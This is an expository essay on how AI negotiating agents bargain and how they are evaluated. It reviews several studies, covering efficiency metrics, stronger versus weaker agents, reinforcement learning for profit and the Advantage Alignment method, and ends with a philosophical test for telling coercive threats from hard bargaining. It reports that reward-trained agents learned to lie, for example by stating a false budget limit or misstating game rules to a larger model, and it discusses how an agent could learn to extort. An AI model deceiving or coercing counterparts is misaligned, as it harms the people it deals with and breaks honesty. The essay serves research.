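Concessions like these can make a deal more efficient. Suppose that A and B start from the even split in the X and Y example, and A learns that B cares about Y. If A hands over its 5 units of Y and asks for nothing, the outcome moves from (35, 25) to (30, 35). The new outcome is on the frontier, but A has lost 5 points. A could have gained 15 points by trading the same Y for X, without making B worse off.

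Something similar happened in a second set of car sale negotiations, where giving both agents the list cut the average distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The buyer's utility rose from 0.650 to 0.725, while the seller's fell from 0.450 to 0.440. An evaluator who looked only at the distance to the frontier would conclude that the agents had learned to trade and would miss the seller's small loss.

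In the disclosure experiments, by contrast, some informed agents took more for themselves. These experiments used different models and showed informed agents the other side's exact values instead of a ranked list.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried a template that made agents name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. The offers looked more like trades, but the deals came no closer to the frontier. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. This may be due to chance, since the rate also differed between two sets of negotiations that used neither the list nor the template (13% and 5%).

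In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the agents' preferences had surprisingly little to do with the final price. The first price that either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much the buyer or the seller cared about price did. An opponent who knew this could expect to gain by opening with an extreme price.

### Similar totals from different behaviour

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents programmed for the task. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with 10 chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, with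 nine proposals per game. The human players could keep their gains as real money.

The researchers calculated the largest total gain the players could make without leaving any of them worse off. With three colours of chip, people reached 59% of it and GPT-4o reached 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%.

People and GPT-4o earned similar totals but bargained very differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, and most of their proposals would have earned them something. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Many of these proposals would have earned them little or lost them money, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. The other players often refused, but each refusal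 used up only one of the game's nine turns.

The total gain is a poor measure of this kind of generosity because it doesn't depend on the price. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.90 each and buys five from a player who values them at $0.20, paying in green chips worth $0.50 each to both. The trade creates a total gain of $3.50 at any price. If the buyer pays 5 green chips, it gains $2 and the seller gains $1.50. If the buyer pays 10, it loses $0.50 and the seller gains $4.

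Agreeing too readily can also reduce the total gain. GPT-4o's agents often used up their chips on an early trade and then couldn't take a better one. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by swapping 9 red chips for 9 blue ones. On the next turn, another player offered 10 blue chips for 10 red ones, which would have been worth $2, but the first player had only one red chip left.

Both language models date from 2024, so the experiment is better evidence of the weakness of total gain as a measure than of how current models bargain. Each group also contained only one type of player, so only another copy of the same model could take advantage of a model's generosity.

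### Stronger and weaker representatives

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which stronger and weaker models bargained with each other. In December 2025, the company had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, which bargained over Slack without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

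Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In two others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People completed about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps were 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus agents may have gained part of their advantage by finding better opportunities, since agents chose whom to deal with.

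People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These averages can hide unfair deals, because a deal that favours the buyer cancels out one that favours the seller. Anthropic also asked people to rank the versions of the market by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the version in which they had Opus and 11 preferred the other. With so few people, a real preference for Opus could easily go undetected.

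The price gaps affect only how the buyer and seller split the surplus. If a bike sells for $38 instead of $65, the buyer keeps $27 that would have gone to the seller, but the total surplus is the same. The two missing deals are more likely to be a loss of efficiency, although counting deals doesn't show how much people would have gained from them.

Asking for an aggressive agent made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for one got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for one didn't pay less.

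Other researchers have found smaller gaps between strong and weak agents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study of retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match. In one negotiation, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent agreed to $900, which was a discount but still $400 over the buyer's budget.

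Yale researchers have also used 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to study which model does better when two agents bargain, and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's December announcement named neither the models nor the winner. A ranking of winners would measure how the agents split the surplus, but not how much of the possible surplus they created.

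Agents can also bargain well and still not get people what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Each agent learned its person's tastes from a five-minute chat. To test what the agents had learned, Anthropic had each person rank ten books. The agents put 61% of the possible pairs in the same order as their person did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

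Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented. When Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A stronger model might therefore win more trades for its owner and still get a book the owner doesn't want.

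### Agreeable, fair or easy to exploit

An agreeable agent can look fair if it meets only agents like itself. Suppose such an agent always proposes (42, 29) in the X and Y example and accepts anything better than no deal. A selfish agent playing A could demand all the X and 9 units of Y, and the agreeable agent would accept. A fair agent playing B would refuse, and if A wouldn't lower its demand, they would have no deal.

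| A's agent | B's agent | Result | Deal? | Efficient? | B's share of its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeable | (42, 29) | yes | yes | 58% |
| Selfish | Agreeable | (69, 2) | yes | yes | 4% |
| Selfish | Fair | (0, 0) | no | no | 0% |

The agreeable pair and the agent that gives nearly everything away have the same agreement rate and the same distance to the Pareto frontier. On both measures, the fair agent looks like the worst negotiator. The split shows that the deal was one-sided, but not whether B was generous, careless or in a weak position.

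Researchers can tell these apart by testing the same agent with and without the power to dictate terms. A fair agent offers more than it has to when it has that power, and resists when the other side tries to take nearly everything. GPT-5.1's sellers did neither in the single-offer version of the disclosure experiments. They took nearly everything when they made the offer and accepted almost nothing for themselves when the other side made it. Someone who saw only the offers they accepted might have thought they were generous.

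Qian and colleagues expect tougher opponents to exploit models that concede as readily as GPT-4o did. They suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have taught the models to avoid friction. Instructions can have a similar effect. AgenticPay, for example, instructed its sellers to maximise profit "while being reasonable".

Models resist some crude attempts to exploit them. Liu and colleagues scripted a buyer that offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into its message, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently refused. The car sellers' losses were harder to spot because they came from successive small concessions that each looked reasonable.

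An agent can also be warm without conceding much. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents, warm agents did better than cold, ruthless ones.

GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. The designer of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its opponents often walked away, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, then use what it learned by listening to "get every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached agreements, created value, claimed a good share and left its opponents feeling good about the negotiation.

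Therapist 2.0 had a selfish aim and a warm manner, so neither an agent's tone nor its opponents' satisfaction is good evidence of fairness. The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because entrants wrote their own instructions and the designers of warm agents may also have prepared them better. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away limits before it started to bargain.

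In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh notes that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal but also caused more deadlocks. Averaging over only completed deals would therefore make them look better than they are.

If a developer chooses between agents by their agreement rate, the agent that accepts every offer will rank highest, even though a selfish opponent can exploit it most easily.

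## What training for reward does to a negotiator

A developer who wants an agent that resists bad offers can use reinforcement learning to reward it for its own gains. What the agent learns depends partly on its opponent. Against a fixed opponent, it only has to learn what that opponent will accept. When two agents learn together, a change in one agent's strategy affects which strategies work well for the other, and both can end up with less than they could have had.

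### A buyer trained to save money

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer's agent against a fixed seller. (They are not the team behind AgenticPay.) Both agents ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and haggled over products listed on Amazon for up to six rounds. The buyer knew its budget $B$, the seller knew its cost $C$, and neither knew the other's number. If they agreed on a price $P$, the buyer's reward was

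$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

When the budget was higher than the cost, the buyer's score was its share of the possible gain. For example, one buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. A price of $56 would score 0, $39.62 would score 0.5, and $23.24 would score 1. Failed talks scored 0. When the budget was below the cost, any deal scored less than 0, so the buyer's best choice was to walk away. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the talks ended with a score of −1.

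The formula has no term for the seller's gain and doesn't directly reward efficiency. A buyer that gets the whole gain in half its negotiations and no deal in the rest scores the same on average as one that always gets half the gain.

The buyer practised in 512 negotiations at each of 60 training steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 products. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at the same product and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The software blocked any reply in which the seller would have sold below cost, so the buyer could not profit from that mistake.

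Liu and colleagues describe four phases of learning. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps, it learned that low offers earned more reward and cut its opening price sharply. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers became too low. Sellers kept refusing, talks dragged on, and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The average reward stalled because the many failures cancelled out the gains from a few very cheap purchases. From step 20 to step 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and made more deals again. After that it lowered its offers again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

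Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, because the talks also grew longer. That is plausible, but the agent may have learned only how long this particular seller holds out before conceding.

The cologne negotiation shows what the persuasion looked like. The untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying it could go no higher. The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the possible gain. The buyer's claim was false, because it still had $26 to spare. Nothing in the reward mentioned lying, but a false limit that the seller believed raised the score as much as a true one would have. (The untrained seller bluffed too. It said it couldn't go below $30.)

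On 128 products that the buyer had not seen in training, it did much better than larger models playing against the same seller:

| Buyer | Average reward | Negotiations that end in a deal | Buyer's share of the gain in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 92.0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | 73.4% | 24% |

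The trained buyer closed as many deals as GPT-5.4, so its advantage over that model came almost entirely out of the seller's share. In this case, training made the buyer greedier but also made the bargaining more efficient, because the untrained buyer lost more than a quarter of its deals and often offered more than its budget.

### What the lost deals cost

The result changed when Liu and colleagues replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not faced in training. The buyer still earned more per negotiation than any other model they tested, but a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal. Any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget is Pareto-efficient, so only failed deals reduce efficiency. The figures below are percentages of the possible gain, with failed talks counted as zero, and the seller's averages are calculated by subtraction.

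| Buyer facing a GPT-5.4 seller | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Lost to failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 40.8% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.2% | 73.2% | 8.6% |

After the switch to the trained buyer, the buyer's side gains 22.6 points and the seller's side loses 39, so their combined total falls by 16.4. The buyer still comes out ahead because it gets about 54% of the gain in each deal it closes, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4, and this more than makes up for the deals it loses. The seller in the sealed-price game made the same trade-off when it asked for more than its cost.

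Hard bargaining loses deals against some opponents but not others. Liu and colleagues also instructed the original seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer closed 76.6% of deals and GPT-5.4 closed 89.3%. But the trained buyer closed more deals than GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller (73.2% versus 63.7%) and the stubborn one (40.0% versus 6.6%). An evaluator who tested against only one kind of seller could conclude that training for profit leads to fewer deals or to more, depending on the seller.

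### A seller with a choice of buyers

Greed can also increase the total gain if it leads an agent to look for a better match. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller with one item to negotiate privately with each of three possible buyers. All three buyers used the buyer model trained in the earlier experiment. The seller could send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer, so it had to decide whom to pursue.

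The selling agent's reward was its profit divided by the profit it would make at the list price, with a maximum of 1. It scored 0 if it sold nothing and −1 if it offered to sell below cost or broke another rule. Over 72 training steps, it first stopped offering to sell below cost, then learned to close more deals, and later learned to raise its prices and find the buyer with the largest budget.

In one test, the seller had a stroller accessory that cost it $18.75, and the three buyers had budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The trained seller asked each buyer for the list price of $34.99, saw which one raised its bids the most, and sold to that buyer for $32.50. The sale created a surplus of $19.62, of which the seller took $13.75. A sale to the buyer with $25.83 could have created only $7.08. The seller looked for the buyer with the most money in order to get a higher price, but this also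 got the item to the buyer to whom it was worth most.

On test products in the same kind of market, the trained seller closed 82.8% of negotiations, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5.1. The trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget, while GPT-5.1 did so in 38.2% of its sales, although it contacted almost every buyer. In this market, the trained agent was both greedier and better at creating surplus.

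With five buyers, less predictable budgets and more revealing opening bids, the trained seller closed 70.7% of negotiations, and GPT-5.1 closed 95.1%. The trained seller still earned a higher average reward, 0.540 against 0.400. It sold to the richest buyer in about 50% of all negotiations and to another buyer in 21%, while GPT-5.1 sold to the richest in about 44% and to another in about 51%. Liu and colleagues don't report total surplus in their main results, but GPT-5.1 probably created more, because it made many more sales to the other buyers and nearly as many to the richest.

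### Profit, deals and honesty

Training with a reward doesn't always produce a tougher negotiator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two small Qwen models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then applied reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model, after which the models recovered the deals but lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues think the models learned to close deals because the reward didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

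Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured honesty as well as profit. They trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, to play the sealed-price game over several rounds, with a message alongside each price. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always worth making. The reward was the trained agent's share of the gain, or zero without a deal. GPT-5.2 then rated the conversations for honesty, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side against one's own interest. An agent that kept quiet about its limit without misleading anyone would score 2.

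When only the buyer knew both limits, training it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the possible gain and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. When only the seller knew both limits, training it raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm, and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72. The trained sellers' deal rate also fell by 13 or 28 percentage points.

The greedier of these sellers sold at an average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer had been getting 63% of the gain in its deals, but now did slightly worse than if it had made no deal. It offered more than it should have even though the seller had no way to punish it, and the software did not block these offers.

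Models were somewhat dishonest even without extra training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models that had not received it, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When one agent knew both limits, its average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the rating for misleading claims that are technically true.

The honesty scores may partly reflect the prices sellers asked rather than the wording of their messages. In one negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. An untrained seller opened with a polite message about a fair price and sold for $5.84. A trained seller opened with a nearly identical message, asked for $7 and sold for $6.50. The judge gave the first seller a 2 for honesty and the second a 0. Calling $7 fair may well be misleading, but the main change was in the price, so someone monitoring only the tone of the messages would have missed it.

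### When both agents learn

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, studies what happens when an opponent can respond to exploitation by changing its habits, which a fixed opponent can't do. They built three ten-round games, all social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so.

The first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Piche and colleagues called the choices A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

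The second game, Split No-Comm, derives from older work on neural networks. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained networks to bargain in words over bundles of items, in a task called Deal or No Deal. Kris Cao and colleagues published a related Negotiation Game in 2018. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 game as one in which two agents took turns proposing how to divide several kinds of items. Each agent knew only its own values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree in time.

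In Split No-Comm, the agents know each other's values and can't talk or walk away. To divide hats, books and balls, each agent names how many of each it wants. If their requests for an item add up to more than there is, they share that item in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten of each item. A values a hat at 10, B values a book at 10, and every other item is worth 1 to both. If A takes the hats, B takes the books and they share the balls equally, each gets 105. If both ask for everything, each gets half of every item, worth 60. As with the even split in the X and Y example, both could do better.

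The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds communication. The agents divide ten coins, and each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. They exchange messages, then name how many coins they want, and both hands are revealed before the next round. Each agent has the winning hand half the time on average. If they always give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand, each averages 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

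Piche and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with an ordinary form of reinforcement learning, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and each copy learns from its own score. The agents ended up playing greedily in every game and every model family, though some had started out more cooperative. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for everything, including items they hardly valued.

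The hats and books example shows why. If B asks only for its fair portion and A asks for everything, A's score rises from 105 to 111.7, while B's falls from 105 to 53.3. Training therefore makes A's greedy request more likely. B can now raise its own score from 53.3 to 60 by asking for everything too, so it learns the same habit. A gains 6.7 points by being greedy first, then loses 51.7 when B follows. Ordinary training doesn't account for this later loss, because each update ignores how A's behaviour will change what B learns.

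Agents that learn together can settle on prices that favour one side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices moved towards the seller in most conditions, and the agents closed fewer deals. When only the buyer knew both sides' limits, the two sides together realised 83.1% of the possible gain, down from 90.0%.

### Misleading a larger model

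When Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents against copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them little, since the other agent was going to ask for everything anyway.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. In this setting, what the agents said could change the outcome. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to outperform the larger one, and the gap kept growing. In some conversations, the Qwen model misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors in its own favour. For instance, it said that its scissors beat the other agent's rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this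 without question and used its reasoning for arithmetic.

The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, although Piche and colleagues could afford only one training run against it. Both opponents were set to low reasoning effort, so we can't tell from either result how a model that thought longer would have done. But the pattern fits the cologne purchase. Although nobody directly rewarded the agents for lying, they said false things when an opponent's response to those statements increased their reward.

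### Rewarding cooperation and answering greed

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that would cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, which means training an agent to take account of how its actions change what the other agent learns. (The same idea can also be used to exploit an opponent.)

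The method relies on a quantity called the advantage. Agent 1's advantage in round $t$, written $A^1_t$, is how much better it does after its action than it would on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

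The first term is agent 1's ordinary self-interest. In the second, $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, which is positive if the round went better than usual for that agent. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds. The discount factor $\gamma$, which Piche and colleagues set to 0.9 or 0.96, gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ scales the whole second term.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 1, and the other agent cooperated in the only earlier round, giving agent 1 an advantage of +2. Agent 1 now does something generous that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Ordinary training would give this action a value of −1 and discourage it. The second term adds 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2), or 4.86, so the total is +3.86 and the generous action becomes more likely. If the other agent had been greedy and agent 1's earlier advantage had been −2,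 the total would be −5.86, and training would discourage generosity much more strongly than ordinary training would. When an action hurts the other agent, the second term changes sign, so it discourages the action after good treatment and encourages it after bad treatment.

Duque and colleagues derive this rule from self-interest. They assume that the other agent tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the higher the return from it. If the other agent has just helped agent 1, agent 1 wants it to do so again, and can encourage this by treating it well in the following rounds, which raises the return from helping. Agent 1 can likewise discourage a harmful action by treating the other agent badly afterwards, which lowers the return from that action. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then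 copying the other side's last move.

They also prove that the extra term doesn't move agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. This keeps good outcomes stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term wouldn't move two agents out of it once they had fully settled there.

To make the method work with language models, Piche and colleagues compared games that shared the same random events, so that an agent would not get credit for a lucky hand. They also had agents play half of their games against older versions of themselves. Agents in Split No-Comm became greedy without these older opponents, and agents in Trust-and-Split barely improved without the shared random events. When they kept the older opponents but removed the extra term from the formula, agents became greedy in every run.

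### Cooperative agents against greedy ones

Piche and colleagues then tested their agents against different kinds of opponents. The table gives average points per round, with the first agent's score first. The cooperative agents in Split No-Comm follow a fixed script. Those in Trust-and-Split learned to cooperate because their reward was the sum of both agents' scores.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
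|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 127.5, 127.5 | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

When the summed-reward agents played each other, they scored within a fraction of a point of the maximum. Against a greedy opponent, they got 17.5 points, less than the 27.5 they would have got by being greedy themselves. The greedy agent got 50.6, slightly more than the 49.9 it would have got by cooperating, so it had no reason to cooperate.

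Greedy agents scored lower than cooperative ones against Advantage Alignment agents, with 30.0 points versus 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and 86.5 versus 102.7 in Split No-Comm. Piche and colleagues confirmed this by training new agents, each rewarded only for its own score, against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents learned to cooperate, although the same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B had produced an exploiter.

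An agent that protects itself by answering greed with greed can still be unfair, because it has a selfish reason to take more from a partner that never retaliates. Against agents that always cooperated in Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment scored 134.0 points and they scored 102.7, although each could have scored 127.5. In Trust-and-Split, it also took the larger share, and both sides scored less than two cooperative agents would have.

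The method also failed in some runs. Piche and colleagues ran it eight times from different random starting points, and in both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs settled into greedy play. The averages above include these runs; without them, Advantage Alignment agents would average about 46 points against themselves in Trust-and-Split. The researchers blame unstable training, in which the models' language gradually degraded.

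All three runs of the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. These runs used settings chosen for Qwen, so better settings might have helped. But the successful results all come from Qwen 2.5, whereas ordinary training produced greedy agents in every family tested.

Piche and colleagues found that telling models to play tit-for-tat was no substitute for training. The models followed the instruction in the prisoner's dilemma but couldn't cooperate reliably in the other two games. Advantage Alignment needs both agents' rewards during training, which two competing companies would be unlikely to share. A company could instead train its agent against copies of that agent and then deploy it, because the finished agent doesn't need other agents' rewards.

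### Exploitation without threats

These experiments give good evidence that training for reward can make a negotiator greedy and deceptive, but little evidence about coercion, because the agents had few ways to coerce anyone. In the price negotiations, an agent could make offers, talk and refuse. A refusal could at worst leave the other side with no deal. When a buyer ended up worse off than with no deal, it had agreed to pay more than its limit.

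Piche and colleagues' games come closer. Agents can't walk away, and one can lower the other's score by asking for everything. In Trust-and-Split, an agent could even threaten to do so unless the other gave way. But the greedy agents asked for everything whatever their partner did, so this wasn't a threat that the partner could avoid by complying.

Liu and colleagues rewarded their buyer only for the final price, so a threat that lowered the price would have scored as well as a good argument that lowered it by the same amount. An agent able to damage the other side's business or reputation could therefore learn to make such threats.

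## Threats, extortion and the line between hard bargaining and coercion

A designer who wants to prevent coercive threats without ruling out ordinary bargaining needs a way to tell the two apart.

### A test for coercion

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, one person coerces another when he announces a consequence that would make some choice less attractive to her, she believes him, and she avoids that choice partly because of it.

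Threats and ordinary offers can have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. But someone who refuses the robber ends up worse off than if the robber had never turned up, while a patient who refuses the drug is no worse off than if the company didn't exist.

The proposer's motive matters too. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a firm that says it will cut its price if its competitor does. The firm is only announcing what it would want to do in that case. By contrast, a driver who threatens to hit any car that doesn't give way would gain nothing from the collision and hopes he won't have to carry out the threat.

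Under a working test, a proposal counts as a coercive threat if refusing it would leave the other side worse off than having no dealings with the proposer, and if the proposer would do the harmful act only to force compliance. Hard bargaining also seeks a larger share, but through demands, delay or refusal, which leave the other side no worse off than they would be without a deal.

Here is how the test sorts some of the moves that A could make against B in the X and Y example, where no deal gives both agents zero:

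| A's move | B's utility if it refuses | Coercive threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens by demanding (69, 2) | 0 at worst | no |
| Walks out because B won't accept (50, 25) | 0 | no |
| Falsely claims to have an offer elsewhere worth 55 | 0 at worst | no |
| Says it will start a rival business, which would pay anyway but cost B 20 | −20 | no |
| Says it will spend 5 to cost B 20 | −20 | yes |
| Says the same, but is bluffing | 0, though B expects −20 | yes |

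The false claim about another offer may be wrong because it is a lie, like the cologne buyer's claim that it could pay no more than $30, but B can still walk away with what it had. The bluff about harm puts the same pressure on B as a sincere threat, as long as B believes it.

Kiener reports in *Coercion* that most theorists think an attempt counts as coercion only if it succeeds, while others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. The second view is more useful for testing agents, because an agent that makes threats is a problem even if the first few targets ignore them.

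### Where the baseline is disputed

To tell a threat from an offer, we can compare what happens if someone refuses a proposal with what would happen if they had no dealings with the proposer. In some cases this works better than comparing refusal with what usually happens. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is a threat because the slave wouldn't be beaten at all without the owner, though it looks like a generous offer when compared with a normal day. A company that attacks a website every night and asks the site's operator for money to stop is also making a threat.

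If the baseline is the usual course of events, a harmless proposal can also look like a threat. *Coercion*, an ethics handout from 2026, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different baseline for this reason.

"No dealings" is harder to define when A has already changed B's options. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island where the only possible employer offers a pittance. Zimmerman considers the offer coercive if the employer also stops anyone from building a boat.

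Suppose agent B has an offer elsewhere worth 25, and agent A pays the other party to withdraw it. A then proposes a deal worth 60 to A and 20 to B, and B gets nothing if it refuses. A is bargaining hard if we compare outcomes with B's position after the withdrawal, but if we compare them with its position before, refusing leaves B 25 points worse off, and A caused that loss only to make B accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be largely about wording, since any coercion seems to lie in blocking the alternative, whatever we call the offer that follows. Someone checking an agent for coercion would need to look at what it did before the talks as well as what it said during them.

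Long relationships raise a similar problem even when nobody has interfered. If B has built its factory around A's parts and A then triples the price, A's refusal to sell for less could leave B worse off than if it had never dealt with A. I would treat this as hard bargaining unless A had promised to keep the price down, but the test doesn't specify when the comparison should begin.

Other philosophers make morality part of their definition of coercion. On Alan Wertheimer's account, a threat is coercive only if it would make someone worse off than they ought to be and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. On this kind of view, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot isn't coercing him, because the threat is legitimate. Kiener contrasts this with non-moral accounts, on which the officer and a robber both coerce, but only the officer has a good reason.

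The working test is non-moral, which makes it easier to apply to software, because a researcher can often measure utilities and check what an agent would gain from a harmful act. But we can't use it to decide when coercion is justified. It also classifies some terrible deals as non-coercive, such as the wages Sen's unemployed workers accept to avoid starving, if the employer didn't cause their unemployment.

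### Nash's theory of variable threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) introduced the theory of variable threats, in which the players' threats set the disagreement point before they bargain.

Suppose that A can cost B 20 points at a cost of 5 to itself. If A commits to doing this when there is no deal, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−5, −20), and the Nash solution maximises

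$$(u_A + 5)(u_B + 20).$$

At the old solution, (50, 25), this product is 55 × 45, or 2,475. At (60, 20) it is 65 × 40, or 2,600, the highest value on the frontier. The threat therefore gives A 10 more points and B 5 fewer, although A never has to carry it out.

We can see which threats pay by solving for A's utility on the first segment of the frontier:

$$u_A = 50 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_A - d_B.$$

Each point that A takes off B's disagreement utility raises A's payoff in the final deal by one point, while each point that A gives up from its own disagreement utility lowers that payoff by half a point. A therefore gains from any threat that would hurt B more than half as much as it hurts A. With a disagreement point of (−5, −20), the formula would give A 67.5, but the first segment ends at 60. Beyond that corner, each extra point for A takes two from B and the product starts to fall, so A gets 60.

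B has the same reason to look for a threat. Suppose it can cost A 45 points at a cost of 5 to itself. If both agents carry out their threats, A ends up at −50 and B at −25. The possible Nash solutions are:

| | B makes no threat | B makes its threat |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | (50, 25) | (32.5, 33.75) |
| A makes its threat | (60, 20) | (50, 25) |

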